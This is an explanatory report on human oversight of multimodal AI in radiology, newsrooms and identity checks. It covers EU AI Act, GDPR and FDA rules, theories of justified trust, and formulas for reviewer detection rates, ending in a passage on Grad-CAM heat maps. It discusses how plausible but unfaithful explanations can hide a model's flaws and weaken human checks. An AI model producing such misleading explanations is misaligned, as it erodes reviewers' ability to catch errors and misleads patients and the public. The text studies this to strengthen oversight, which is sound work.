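# Human oversight of explanations from multimodal AI in medicine, journalism and public administration

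## What the human check is expected to do in medicine, journalism and public administration

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as images and text. One might generate a written report from an X-ray, while another might check a video and its soundtrack for signs of fakery. Because these models make mistakes, hospitals, newsrooms and public offices often have a person, called the reviewer, accept, change or reject the output before it is used. Developers often help the reviewer by providing an explanation, which is anything displayed with an output to show why the model gave it, such as a box around part of an image or a few sentences of reasoning.

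This arrangement is usually called human oversight. Legislators in the European Union and regulators in the United States rely on it, and some of them specify in detail what the reviewer should be able to do.

### Three reviewers

A radiologist opens a chest X-ray alongside a draft report written by AI. The draft mentions fluid around the left lung, and the software has drawn a box around that area on the image. The radiologist can use years of training to check the draft against the image, but other patients are waiting. The draft may describe fluid that is not there, put it on the wrong side, or leave out a small tumour. Omissions are harder to spot from the explanation, because the software draws no box around a tumour it did not detect.

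A stranger sends a news editor a video that appears to show a minister taking a bribe. A detection tool labels it "probably synthetic" on the grounds that the lips drift out of time with the sound and the shadows fall in two directions. Looking harder at the video may not settle the matter the way looking at the X-ray can for the radiologist, but the editor can also phone the sender or search for footage of the same scene from another angle. If the verdict is wrong and the editor follows it, the newsroom drops a true story, while the opposite mistake leads it to publish a fake.

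An official has to decide whether an applicant is the person pictured in an identity document. Software has compared the two faces and reports a match, with a similarity score and perhaps colouring that shows which parts of the face counted most. If the match is false and the official agrees with it, an impostor obtains a document or benefit in someone else's name. If the software misses a true match, a genuine applicant is refused. Face-matching software often processes only images, and it is multimodal only if the model also reads the printed details on the document or writes out a reason.

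### Explanations, and how to score the reviewer

Explanations come in several kinds. A marked region is a box or outline around the part of an image on which an output is supposedly based. A heat map, or saliency map, colours each region of an image by a score for how much it influenced the output. A modality score is a number for how much each kind of input contributed, such as an X-ray or the patient's notes. A written reason is text that the model generates to support its answer, called a chain of thought when it comes before the answer. A similar past case might be an earlier scan with a confirmed diagnosis. A cited source is a document or web page where the reviewer can look up the claim.

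Faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what determined the model's output, is easily confused with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Suppose the chest X-ray model has learned to report fluid whenever it detects a drainage tube, because most patients with tubes in its training images also had fluid. A box over the base of the lung, with a sentence about how fluid blurs the outline there, would be plausible but unfaithful. It would make the output more convincing and hide the flaw. A heat map that highlighted the tube would be faithful, and it would look wrong to the radiologist, who would then have a reason to distrust the draft.

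Measuring a reviewer's performance requires two rates. The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. In a hypothetical batch of 200 drafts, 20 are wrong. A radiologist who rejects 12 of the wrong drafts and 9 of the 180 correct ones has an error detection rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 5%. Either rate alone would be misleading, since a reviewer who rejected every draft would catch every error but also reject every correct draft.

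Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting its correct ones. One suspected cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. A possible remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think first, for example by having them record a judgement before they see the model's.

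### Which rules apply in December 2026

Most of the law relevant to these three reviewers is European. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which it identifies in two ways. An AI system that falls under one of the product laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, is generally high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control.

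| Rule | What it concerns | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | What the reviewer of a high-risk system must be able to do | Not yet applicable: starts 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The explanation that a person can demand after a decision | Applicable since 2 August 2026, with doubts about its present reach |
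| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Labels on AI text about public matters, with an exemption for reviewed text | Applicable since 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions that no person takes | Applicable since 2018 |
| US guidance on decision support software | Whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation | Current version dated 29 January 2026; not binding |

Article 14's duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The legislators said that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

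The postponement lasts longer in practice than the dates suggest. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly, and so are further units of the same model. An X-ray tool first sold in early 2028 could therefore remain in use for years without ever having to comply with Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For medical devices and certain other products, the European Union has also empowered the Commission, its executive, to limit specific requirements, including human oversight, where the product law already gives equal protection.

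### The abilities in Article 14

Article 14 puts its main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In the current text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider has to enable the reviewer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

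- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, with regard to the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt.

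This list mentions interpretation tools only as an example of something to take into account, and Article 14 does not require providers to attach an explanation to every output. It also sets no error detection rate that reviewers must reach. Article 26 requires the deployer, the hospital or office that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

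The item on automation bias is unusual in a law of this kind. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the drafting history does not explain why. They also see a mismatch between the Act's division of duties between provider and deployer and the causes of the bias, which lie partly in the software's design and partly in the workplace and the person. The wording is also weak because it requires only awareness. A radiologist who knows about automation bias meets that standard even if the knowledge does not change how they read the next draft.

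The radiologist's drafting tool will normally be high-risk because it falls under the medical device rules. No entry in Annex III covers a newsroom's video detector, so the editor cannot rely on Article 14.

An official's ordinary check of one face against one document can fall outside the high-risk rules altogether, while a database search for the same face falls under the strictest of them. Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) leaves out systems whose sole purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be, and its entry on migration and border control leaves out the verification of travel documents. The Digital Omnibus did not change this. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification, which typically means searching for a face in a database of many people, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed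 it. EU or national law can waive the second confirmation in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### Explanations owed to the person affected

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* lets an affected person demand an explanation from the deployer of an Annex III system after a decision based on the system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A heat map would not satisfy that duty, but the deployer need not describe the model's inner workings.

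The right to an explanation still applies when a person makes the final decision, but it covers only systems listed in Annex III. A patient whose X-ray went through a drafting tool that is high-risk only as a medical device therefore cannot rely on it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively. On that view, the affected person acts as a second reviewer who has less expertise than the first but more reason to look closely.

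The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but someone who invoked it in December 2026 might still meet two objections. First, the article covers high-risk systems, and the provision that makes an Annex III system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Second, the exemption for systems already on the market, read literally, covers nearly everything in use today. A court could read the text differently on either point.

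### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the outcome. The Digital Omnibus on AI does not change the GDPR.

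The word "solely" matters a great deal. An official at the counter who turns an applicant away because the screen reports no match has formally taken the decision, but may have contributed nothing to it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, argues that an operator who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has, in effect, made the process automated. The EDPS does not offer this as a legal interpretation, but it suggests a practical presumption that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it ran on its own.

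### The editor's exemption

The relevant provision for journalism is Article 50(4). Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificial. The duty extends well beyond newspapers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, give examples including an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision and a weather institute's storm warning on social media.

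A publisher can omit the label only if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, which means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The European Commission (2026) interprets the first condition strictly. Human review is a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and it must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control requires an editor with the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and an editorial policy that exists only on paper do not count. The exemption lapses if a model substantially rewrites the text after the editor has approved it.

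The editorial review exemption in Article 50(4) is the most concrete description of a human check in any of the European texts, but it covers only part of an editor's work. It applies only to text. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page, deployers must label deepfakes, meaning realistic artificial images, audio and video that would falsely appear authentic, even after editorial review, though evidently artistic or satirical works get a lighter form of disclosure. This duty falls on whoever used AI to make or alter the material. For an editor checking whether a stranger's video is genuine, Article 50(4) provides no standard for the check and no right to an explanation from the detector.

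### The American test

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on the human check. In 2016 Congress excluded decision support software that meets all of four criteria from the legal definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets those criteria in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) guidance. The version of 29 January 2026 replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

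The fourth criterion requires that the software be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional relies primarily on their own judgement. The FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by stating what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. They should also identify the inputs and describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that a clinician can judge whether the evidence fits the patient. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag what is missing or unexpected. The FDA also warns against overloading the user with information, and notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design works.

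Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA connects this lack of time with automation bias, which it says leads to errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. The radiologist who signs a draft report that omits a tumour has made an error of omission.

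For a multimodal model, though, the first criterion usually settles the question before the fourth is considered, because software that analyses a medical image remains a device however well its output is explained. The FDA counts X-rays, scans and pathology slides as medical images, along with ordinary photographs that software analyses for a medical purpose. Two examples in the guidance closely resemble the radiologist's case. In the first, software uses a radiologist's findings to propose a summary for the report, with a specific diagnostic recommendation, for the radiologist to revise and finalise. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against that software. In the second, the software does the same job but analyses the image to produce the findings, so it stays under FDA oversight as a device. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reports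 that Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute read the guidance the same way and expected it to have little effect on traditional radiology AI.

So the American rules exempt software from device regulation when it works from text and records and a competent reader can review the basis for its output, but not when it analyzes images.

### When oversight is effective

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight to be effective but does not define "effective". In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a definition and compare it with the Act. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions for a person to achieve this.

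The first is causal power, meaning that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A robot on a factory floor may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the committee can disregard the ranking and report the fault. A stop button that does not work gives the person only a "pseudo-option". The second is epistemic access. The person needs sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out. Someone who monitors a fleet of driverless cars through hours without incident may lose it because no normal person could keep paying attention. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

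Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, and they define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They allow that a different purpose, such as accuracy or accountability, could lead to a different definition. They look at the system's design, the individual and the working environment for factors that help or hinder the four conditions.

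The scheme is useful here mainly because it shows that an explanation helps only with epistemic access. An explanation doesn't relieve the pressure on an official whose manager counts every override as a delay, or the fatigue of a radiologist at the end of a night shift. Article 14 covers causal power fairly well, through the abilities to override and to stop, and it covers epistemic access through the abilities to understand, monitor and interpret. The closest it gets to self-control is awareness of automation bias, and it lists nothing about what the reviewer wants.

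### The assumption underneath

Even when these conditions are met, the rules still depend on an informed person noticing when an output is wrong. They rely on this to different degrees. Article 14 treats oversight as one protection among several, aimed particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. Article 50(4) removes the label because an editor has checked the text, so readers have no other warning. The fourth American criterion relies on the human check even more, because the check helps to take software outside device regulation. Article 22 of the GDPR gives weight to human intervention but does not specify how well the person must perform. Article 86, if BEUC is right about its purpose, depends on the affected person spotting what the reviewer missed.

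The EDPS warns that deployers and the people affected may wrongly assume that operators will detect and deal with any anomaly. Researchers can measure whether radiologists, editors and officials do notice wrong outputs, and whether an explanation makes them more likely to.

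## Theory: when an explanation and a human check justify confidence

A hospital trusts a draft report more once a radiologist has signed it. This is reasonable only if radiologists are more likely to sign correct drafts than incorrect ones. Most philosophers who write on the subject first consider the model without a human check, and ask what could justify believing the output of a system whose workings nobody can follow. Some require access to the model's reasons, while others require evidence from outside the model that it is usually right.

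### Access to the model's reasons

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defines the access account but rejects it. The account holds that a person is justified in believing an output when someone has shown the path through the algorithm that led to it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path. The radiologist would need to know that the model reported fluid because of the blurred outline at the base of the lung, not because of a drainage tube.

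Most explanation tools struggle to show how a model actually reached its output, because they work after the fact and approximate a model too complex to read directly. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) lists the main objections to such tools before defending them. Researchers have proved that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to produce explanations that are both interpretable to people and faithful to the model. Others have shown that popular methods of scoring each input's influence can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. Critics also warn of "false hope", an impression of understanding without a reliable basis. Oh replies that an approximate explanation can still be valuable in science because it suggests hypotheses for researchers to test. That seems right for a laboratory, but a radiologist with patients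 waiting cannot run an experiment to test the explanation.

Durán's objection would apply even to a perfectly faithful explanation. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance. A complete account of how the network used the curve of a person's mouth would show how it classified the face, but would give no reason to believe the classification.

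But the same example also partly supports explanations, because such an account would give people good reason to distrust the verdict, just as a heat map highlighting the drainage tube would. Seeing a model's reasons may help reviewers more with catching bad outputs, which is their job, than with confirming good ones.

### Reliability shown from outside

Durán's alternative is computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and people must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of what Durán calls reliability indicators. These are of three types:

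- technical performance, such as accuracy, error handling and validation against data from earlier patients;
- scientific practice, meaning that the algorithm builds in sound theories and concepts and that people with relevant expertise helped to make it;
- social assessment, which includes debate, testing and replication by communities that could have rejected it.

Durán compares this with how scientists come to trust a microscope, which they base on the optics behind it, the user's knowledge and a community able to challenge the user's reports. The face classifier fails the test despite its high score because no accepted body of knowledge connects facial features with crime.

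Reliabilism has an obvious appeal in medicine. Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors often lack a theory of why a treatment works, and that choosing an explainable model over a more accurate one could leave diseases undiagnosed. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes this as the standard case against requiring explanations. On this view, it is hard to see what a patient gains from a model that someone can explain but that gives worse results.

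A reliabilist would tell a doctor who disagrees with the model to defer to whichever of them is more reliable, but Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that often nobody knows which one is. The answer may differ between the whole population, the local community and patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these levels. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

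A model can also become less reliable after it has been validated. If a hospital changes its records software, the model may receive data in an unfamiliar format and become less accurate. If the developer updates the model in response, Hatherley notes, the new version may give a different diagnosis for a patient identical in every relevant respect to an earlier one. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, and the validation study may describe a version that is no longer in use.

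More basically, we can know that an algorithm is right most of the time without knowing which of today's outputs are wrong. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) extends reliabilism to a person and a model working together under a fixed procedure. A patient then has reason to accept a signed report to the extent that the radiologist and the model together have a good record at that task and follow sound practices. The pair seems the right thing to evaluate, because the patient receives the report only after the radiologist has checked it.

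### Outcomes as an argument for explanations

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that outcomes are what matter, and argues that they are a reason to provide explanations in many current uses. A person usually makes the final decision, so the model's accuracy does not alone determine how good the decision is. In one experiment Buijsman cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with a model that was 86% accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the model. In another experiment, with 181 professional recruiters, those who had an 85% accurate model did worse than those who had a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. Buijsman adds that people also need explanations after the decision, since an applicant cannot rebut reasoning that nobody can state.

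The argument is weakest in its evidence that explanations solve this problem. Buijsman concedes that showing people feature scores or counterfactuals (what would have had to differ for the output to change) has improved their decisions little or not at all. He replies that participants in these studies also got no better at predicting the model's behaviour, so the explanations had not given them real understanding. That reply is fair, but it makes much of his argument a prediction about explanations that developers have not yet built. He also accepts that if an opaque model produces better final results despite these problems, there is no argument against it based on outcomes.

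He advises against arrangements that reduce people to checking outputs. One sepsis tool he describes suggests hypotheses and further tests but gives no diagnosis, so the doctor can justify the diagnosis entirely from test results.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can deserve trust without any explanation. They use a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act regardless of who did it or why. Explaining an output would require motivating reasons, which after-the-fact methods cannot supply, while justifying it requires only normative reasons.

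If the X-ray model that reacts to drainage tubes draws a box over fluid that is really there, the box leads the radiologist to a normative reason for the report, even though the tube produced the output. The radiologist is right to sign this draft. If the next patient has a tube but no fluid, the box protects against error only if the radiologist looks at the lung again and sees that it is clear.

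### How much confidence an accepted output deserves

Sterz and colleagues defined effective oversight by the conditions it requires. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the record of a 2025 research seminar, also discusses how to measure it, for instance by how often reviewers detect and override wrong outputs. Three such rates are enough to calculate how much confidence in an accepted output is justified.

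Let a be the model's accuracy, s the reviewer's error detection rate and f the false rejection rate. A share a of all outputs is correct, and the reviewer accepts 1 − f of those, which gives a(1 − f). A share 1 − a is wrong, and the reviewer lets through 1 − s of those, which gives (1 − a)(1 − s). The probability that an accepted output is correct is therefore

**a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − s)]**

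When s equals f, the factor (1 − f) cancels and the result is a, so the check adds nothing. For example, a reviewer who rejects half of all outputs by tossing a coin detects 50% of errors, but the outputs they accept are no more trustworthy than before. If s is lower than f, the reviewer's acceptance is a reason for less confidence.

The following table uses illustrative figures to compare the same reviewer with and without a persuasive explanation. The explanation makes every output more convincing, whether it is right or wrong.

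| Per 1,000 outputs, illustrative | No explanation | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy, a | 90% | 90% |
| Error detection rate, s | 60% | 35% |
| False rejection rate, f | 10% | 3% |
| Correct outputs accepted | 810 | 873 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 | 65 |
| Confidence due to an accepted output | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| Threshold for rejecting, c | 0.51 | 1.13 |

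With the persuasive explanation, the reviewer rejects 62 outputs instead of 150 and probably works faster, but 25 more errors get through and each accepted output deserves slightly less confidence. A manager who tracked only how often the reviewer agreed with the model might see this as an improvement.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to report one of them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to oversight, where the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. The reviewer gathers some evidence that an output is wrong, and rejects it if the evidence passes a threshold. The two measures are

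**d′ = z(s) − z(f)** and **c = −½[z(s) + z(f)]**

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. For the reviewer without an explanation, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so sensitivity is 1.53. A reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones has a sensitivity of zero. A higher c means that the reviewer demands more evidence before rejecting. In the example the persuasive explanation barely changes sensitivity, from 1.53 to 1.50, but more than doubles the threshold.

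A higher threshold is not always a mistake. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the best place for it depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. The reviewer should reject when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

**β\* = (P(correct) / P(wrong)) × (V₁ + C₁) / (V₂ + C₂)**

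Here V₁ is the value of accepting a correct output, C₁ the cost of rejecting one, V₂ the value of catching an error and C₂ the cost of missing one. If the model is 90% accurate, the first ratio is 9, so a reviewer for whom the two mistakes matter equally should reject only on strong evidence. In the table, the persuasive explanation avoids 63 needless rejections but lets 25 more errors through. The explanation is worth having only if a missed error does less than about 2.5 times the harm of a needless rejection, which might be true for a clumsy photo caption but is hard to believe for a missed tumour.

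Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found such a shift. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. People who received a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people with no help, and the estimated shift was largest when an explanation and cues about uncertainty accompanied the recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their threshold was no different. The puzzles contained no images, and a "hit" meant finding a theme, not rejecting a wrong output, so the size of the effect may not carry over to radiologists. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested advice from a multimodal system, likewise reports no sign that explanations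 raised adherence to correct advice more than to incorrect advice.

### When the reviewer and the model fail on the same cases

Multiplying the error rates of a model and a human checker gives the rate at which both are wrong only if their errors are independent. If a model and a radiologist working alone are each wrong on 10% of X-rays, both will be wrong on 1% if their errors are independent, but the figure could be as high as 10% if they miss the same faint fractures.

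The confidence formula avoids this error if someone measures s on the model's own mistakes. Even then, the average can be misleading. Suppose that, in the example without the explanation, the 1,000 outputs come from 800 clear images and 200 faint ones. The model gets 40 of the clear images wrong, and the reviewer catches 36 of those errors. It gets 60 of the faint images wrong, and the reviewer catches 24. The false rejection rate is 10% for both kinds of image. Overall, the reviewer still catches 60 of 100 errors, and confidence in an accepted output is still 95.3%. But that confidence should be 99.4% if the image is clear and only 77.8% if it is faint.

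A hospital that tested its radiologists by planting obvious errors would learn very little about how well they read faint images. Similarly, Ferrario and colleagues point out that good average performance can hide a group of patients for whom the person and the model do badly together.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for oversight, helps explain why a model and its human reviewer can fail on the same cases. A reviewer can detect a problem only if a cue to it is accessible, observable and timely, and the reviewer is able to notice that cue. When a medical image contains too little information, both the model and the radiologist have little evidence on which to base a judgment.

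### Two standards of success

The formula covers accepted outputs, but someone also has to decide the rejected cases. Researchers judge the whole arrangement by comparing its final decisions with one of two standards. *Beating the model alone* means making fewer errors than the model would if its outputs were used without review. If the arrangement doesn't meet this standard, including a reviewer needs some other justification, such as accountability. *Not falling below the unaided person* means making no more errors than the person would without the model.

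Researchers use "complementarity" for the stricter result in which a person and a model together do better than either does alone. Ferrario and colleagues write it as L(team) < min{L(person), L(model)}, where L is the measured error. They point out that nobody can calculate it until the right answers are known, and that a poor reviewer and a poor model can achieve it by doing only slightly better together. It also leaves out the time a review takes, and an improvement of half a percentage point may not be worth doubling the reading time.

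A persuasive explanation can raise accuracy while weakening the human check. If the cases in the table are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bone is broken, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one and rejecting a right answer produces the wrong one. Without the explanation, the reviewer makes 810 + 60 = 870 right decisions, fewer than the model's 900. With it, the reviewer makes 873 + 35 = 908, more than the model. A trial that reported only accuracy would make this explanation look like a success, although the reviewer now catches 35 errors instead of 60.

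It is also useful to compare people's performance with and without AI on only the cases where the model is wrong, because an average over all cases can hide a decline there. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, note that in earlier experiments people did worse on those cases than they would have done without AI.

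If an experiment records people's judgements before they see the model's, it can also show who changed their mind and whether they were right to. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures for this, which Campagner and colleagues (2026) also set out as formulas:

- **Relative AI reliance** takes the cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the model's answer.
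- **Relative self-reliance** takes the cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A single reliance score would hide that difference. Both measures also leave out cases where the person and the model were both wrong from the start, as the scheme in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) shows. A radiologist could therefore have perfect relative self-reliance and still sign every report in which both the radiologist and the model missed a faint fracture.

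A deeper objection to grading people case by case is that it can count sensible reliance as over-reliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time, advised by a model that is right 99.999% of the time. If that person defers to the model on a rare case where it is wrong, they have over-relied by the usual definition, even though deferring was clearly sensible. Fok and Weld would instead judge whether the person followed the model when it could be *expected* to do better. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, similarly separate how often people follow advice from how well they can tell situations apart. A reviewer may therefore have been careful even when a low error detection rate shows that the check is weak.

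### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

An explanation raises sensitivity only if it makes right and wrong outputs look different to the reviewer. Fok and Weld argue that it can do this only to the extent that it lets the reviewer verify the answer. In their example, an AI states whether there is a way through a maze. The reviewer would have to solve the maze to check this, but if the AI also draws the path, the reviewer can trace it in seconds. Many problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution may take exponentially long but confirming one is quick.

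Highlighted text sometimes works in the same way. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show that a review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld describe a model that misjudges such a review as wrong for a plausible reason. A model can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the person may reject a correct answer, or at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

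On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision, because the path through the maze is valid or invalid regardless of how the AI found it. Faithful explanations may still help people learn over time how a model tends to behave, and help developers repair it.

Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from published experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score had achieved the same without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, and all three image classification experiments fell into the group without verification. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation consistent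 with this pattern, in which people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while people who used its explanations reported relying on it more.

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If studying the explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the answer. They tested this in five maze studies with 731 participants and a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who saw an explanation over-relied as much as people who saw only the answer. On harder mazes, where the explanation saved more work, it reduced over-reliance. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers paid more.

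Mazes are unusually easy to check, and few hospitals pay reviewers for each error they catch. Still, the cost-benefit account implies that reviewers gain less from each check as a model becomes more accurate. When a model is right 90% of the time, nine out of ten checks change nothing, and at 99% accuracy, 99 out of 100 change nothing. This could be why the recruiters with the more accurate model made less effort.

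### A fracture, a video and a benefit claim

Checking an X-ray for a visible fracture is similar to checking the maze. If the model reports a broken wrist and draws a box around the break, a trained reader can check that spot for a fracture line. This is much quicker than searching every bone, so both accounts predict that the box will help the reader reject false alarms. It should help far less when the model reports no fracture, since checking that answer means repeating the original task of reading the whole image. Mazes have the same asymmetry, since a faulty path does not prove that no path exists. A hospital should therefore measure separately how well readers detect false alarms and how well they detect missed fractures.

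Editors often cannot tell where a video came from by watching it. An editor can replay the clip and confirm that the lips drift out of time with the sound, as the detector reported. But compression or a bad connection could have the same effect in genuine footage, so confirming the drift does not confirm the detector's verdict. A more useful explanation would cite evidence from outside the clip, such as a link to an earlier upload of the same scene with different sound. Following that link takes less work than a fresh search and could settle the matter. If the detector finds no earlier upload, that is only weak evidence that the clip is genuine. The cost-benefit account implies that editors will be most willing to phone the source when a mistake would be embarrassing, and most likely to accept the detector's verdict on minor stories close to a deadline.

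An eligibility decision can depend on facts that are not in the file. For example, a model might read an applicant's form and scanned payslips, then draft a refusal because the income is above the limit. It cites the payslip, so the official can quickly check the figure. This check should catch most misreadings, but it will not reveal that the applicant lost their job last week, because the official and the model are using the same outdated document.

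This limits how many errors the check can detect. Suppose the model is 90% accurate and half of its errors come from facts outside the file. An official who reads the file perfectly and never rejects a correct output still detects only half of the errors, so an accepted output deserves 94.7% confidence. Detecting more errors requires new information. The applicant already has it and would see at once that the cited payslip comes from a job that has ended, so the payslip may be more useful in a letter to the applicant than on the official's screen.

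## Computer tests of heat maps, marked regions and modality scores

An official can check a cited payslip in seconds by looking for the figure. A heat map is harder to check because it is useful only if the coloured area influenced the output, which nobody can confirm by looking at the image. Researchers can test this by computer, changing the model or its inputs and recording what happens to the map and the output. No reviewer takes part in these tests, so the results concern only the explanation.

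### How Grad-CAM colours an image

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a widely used way to make a heat map. It was built for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers for how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM turns these grids into one picture:

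1. Choose the finding to explain, such as fluid, and take the model's raw score for it, y.
2. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient, which is how fast the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients across each feature map to get its weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero.
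5. Stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

Steps 3 and 4 are, in symbols,

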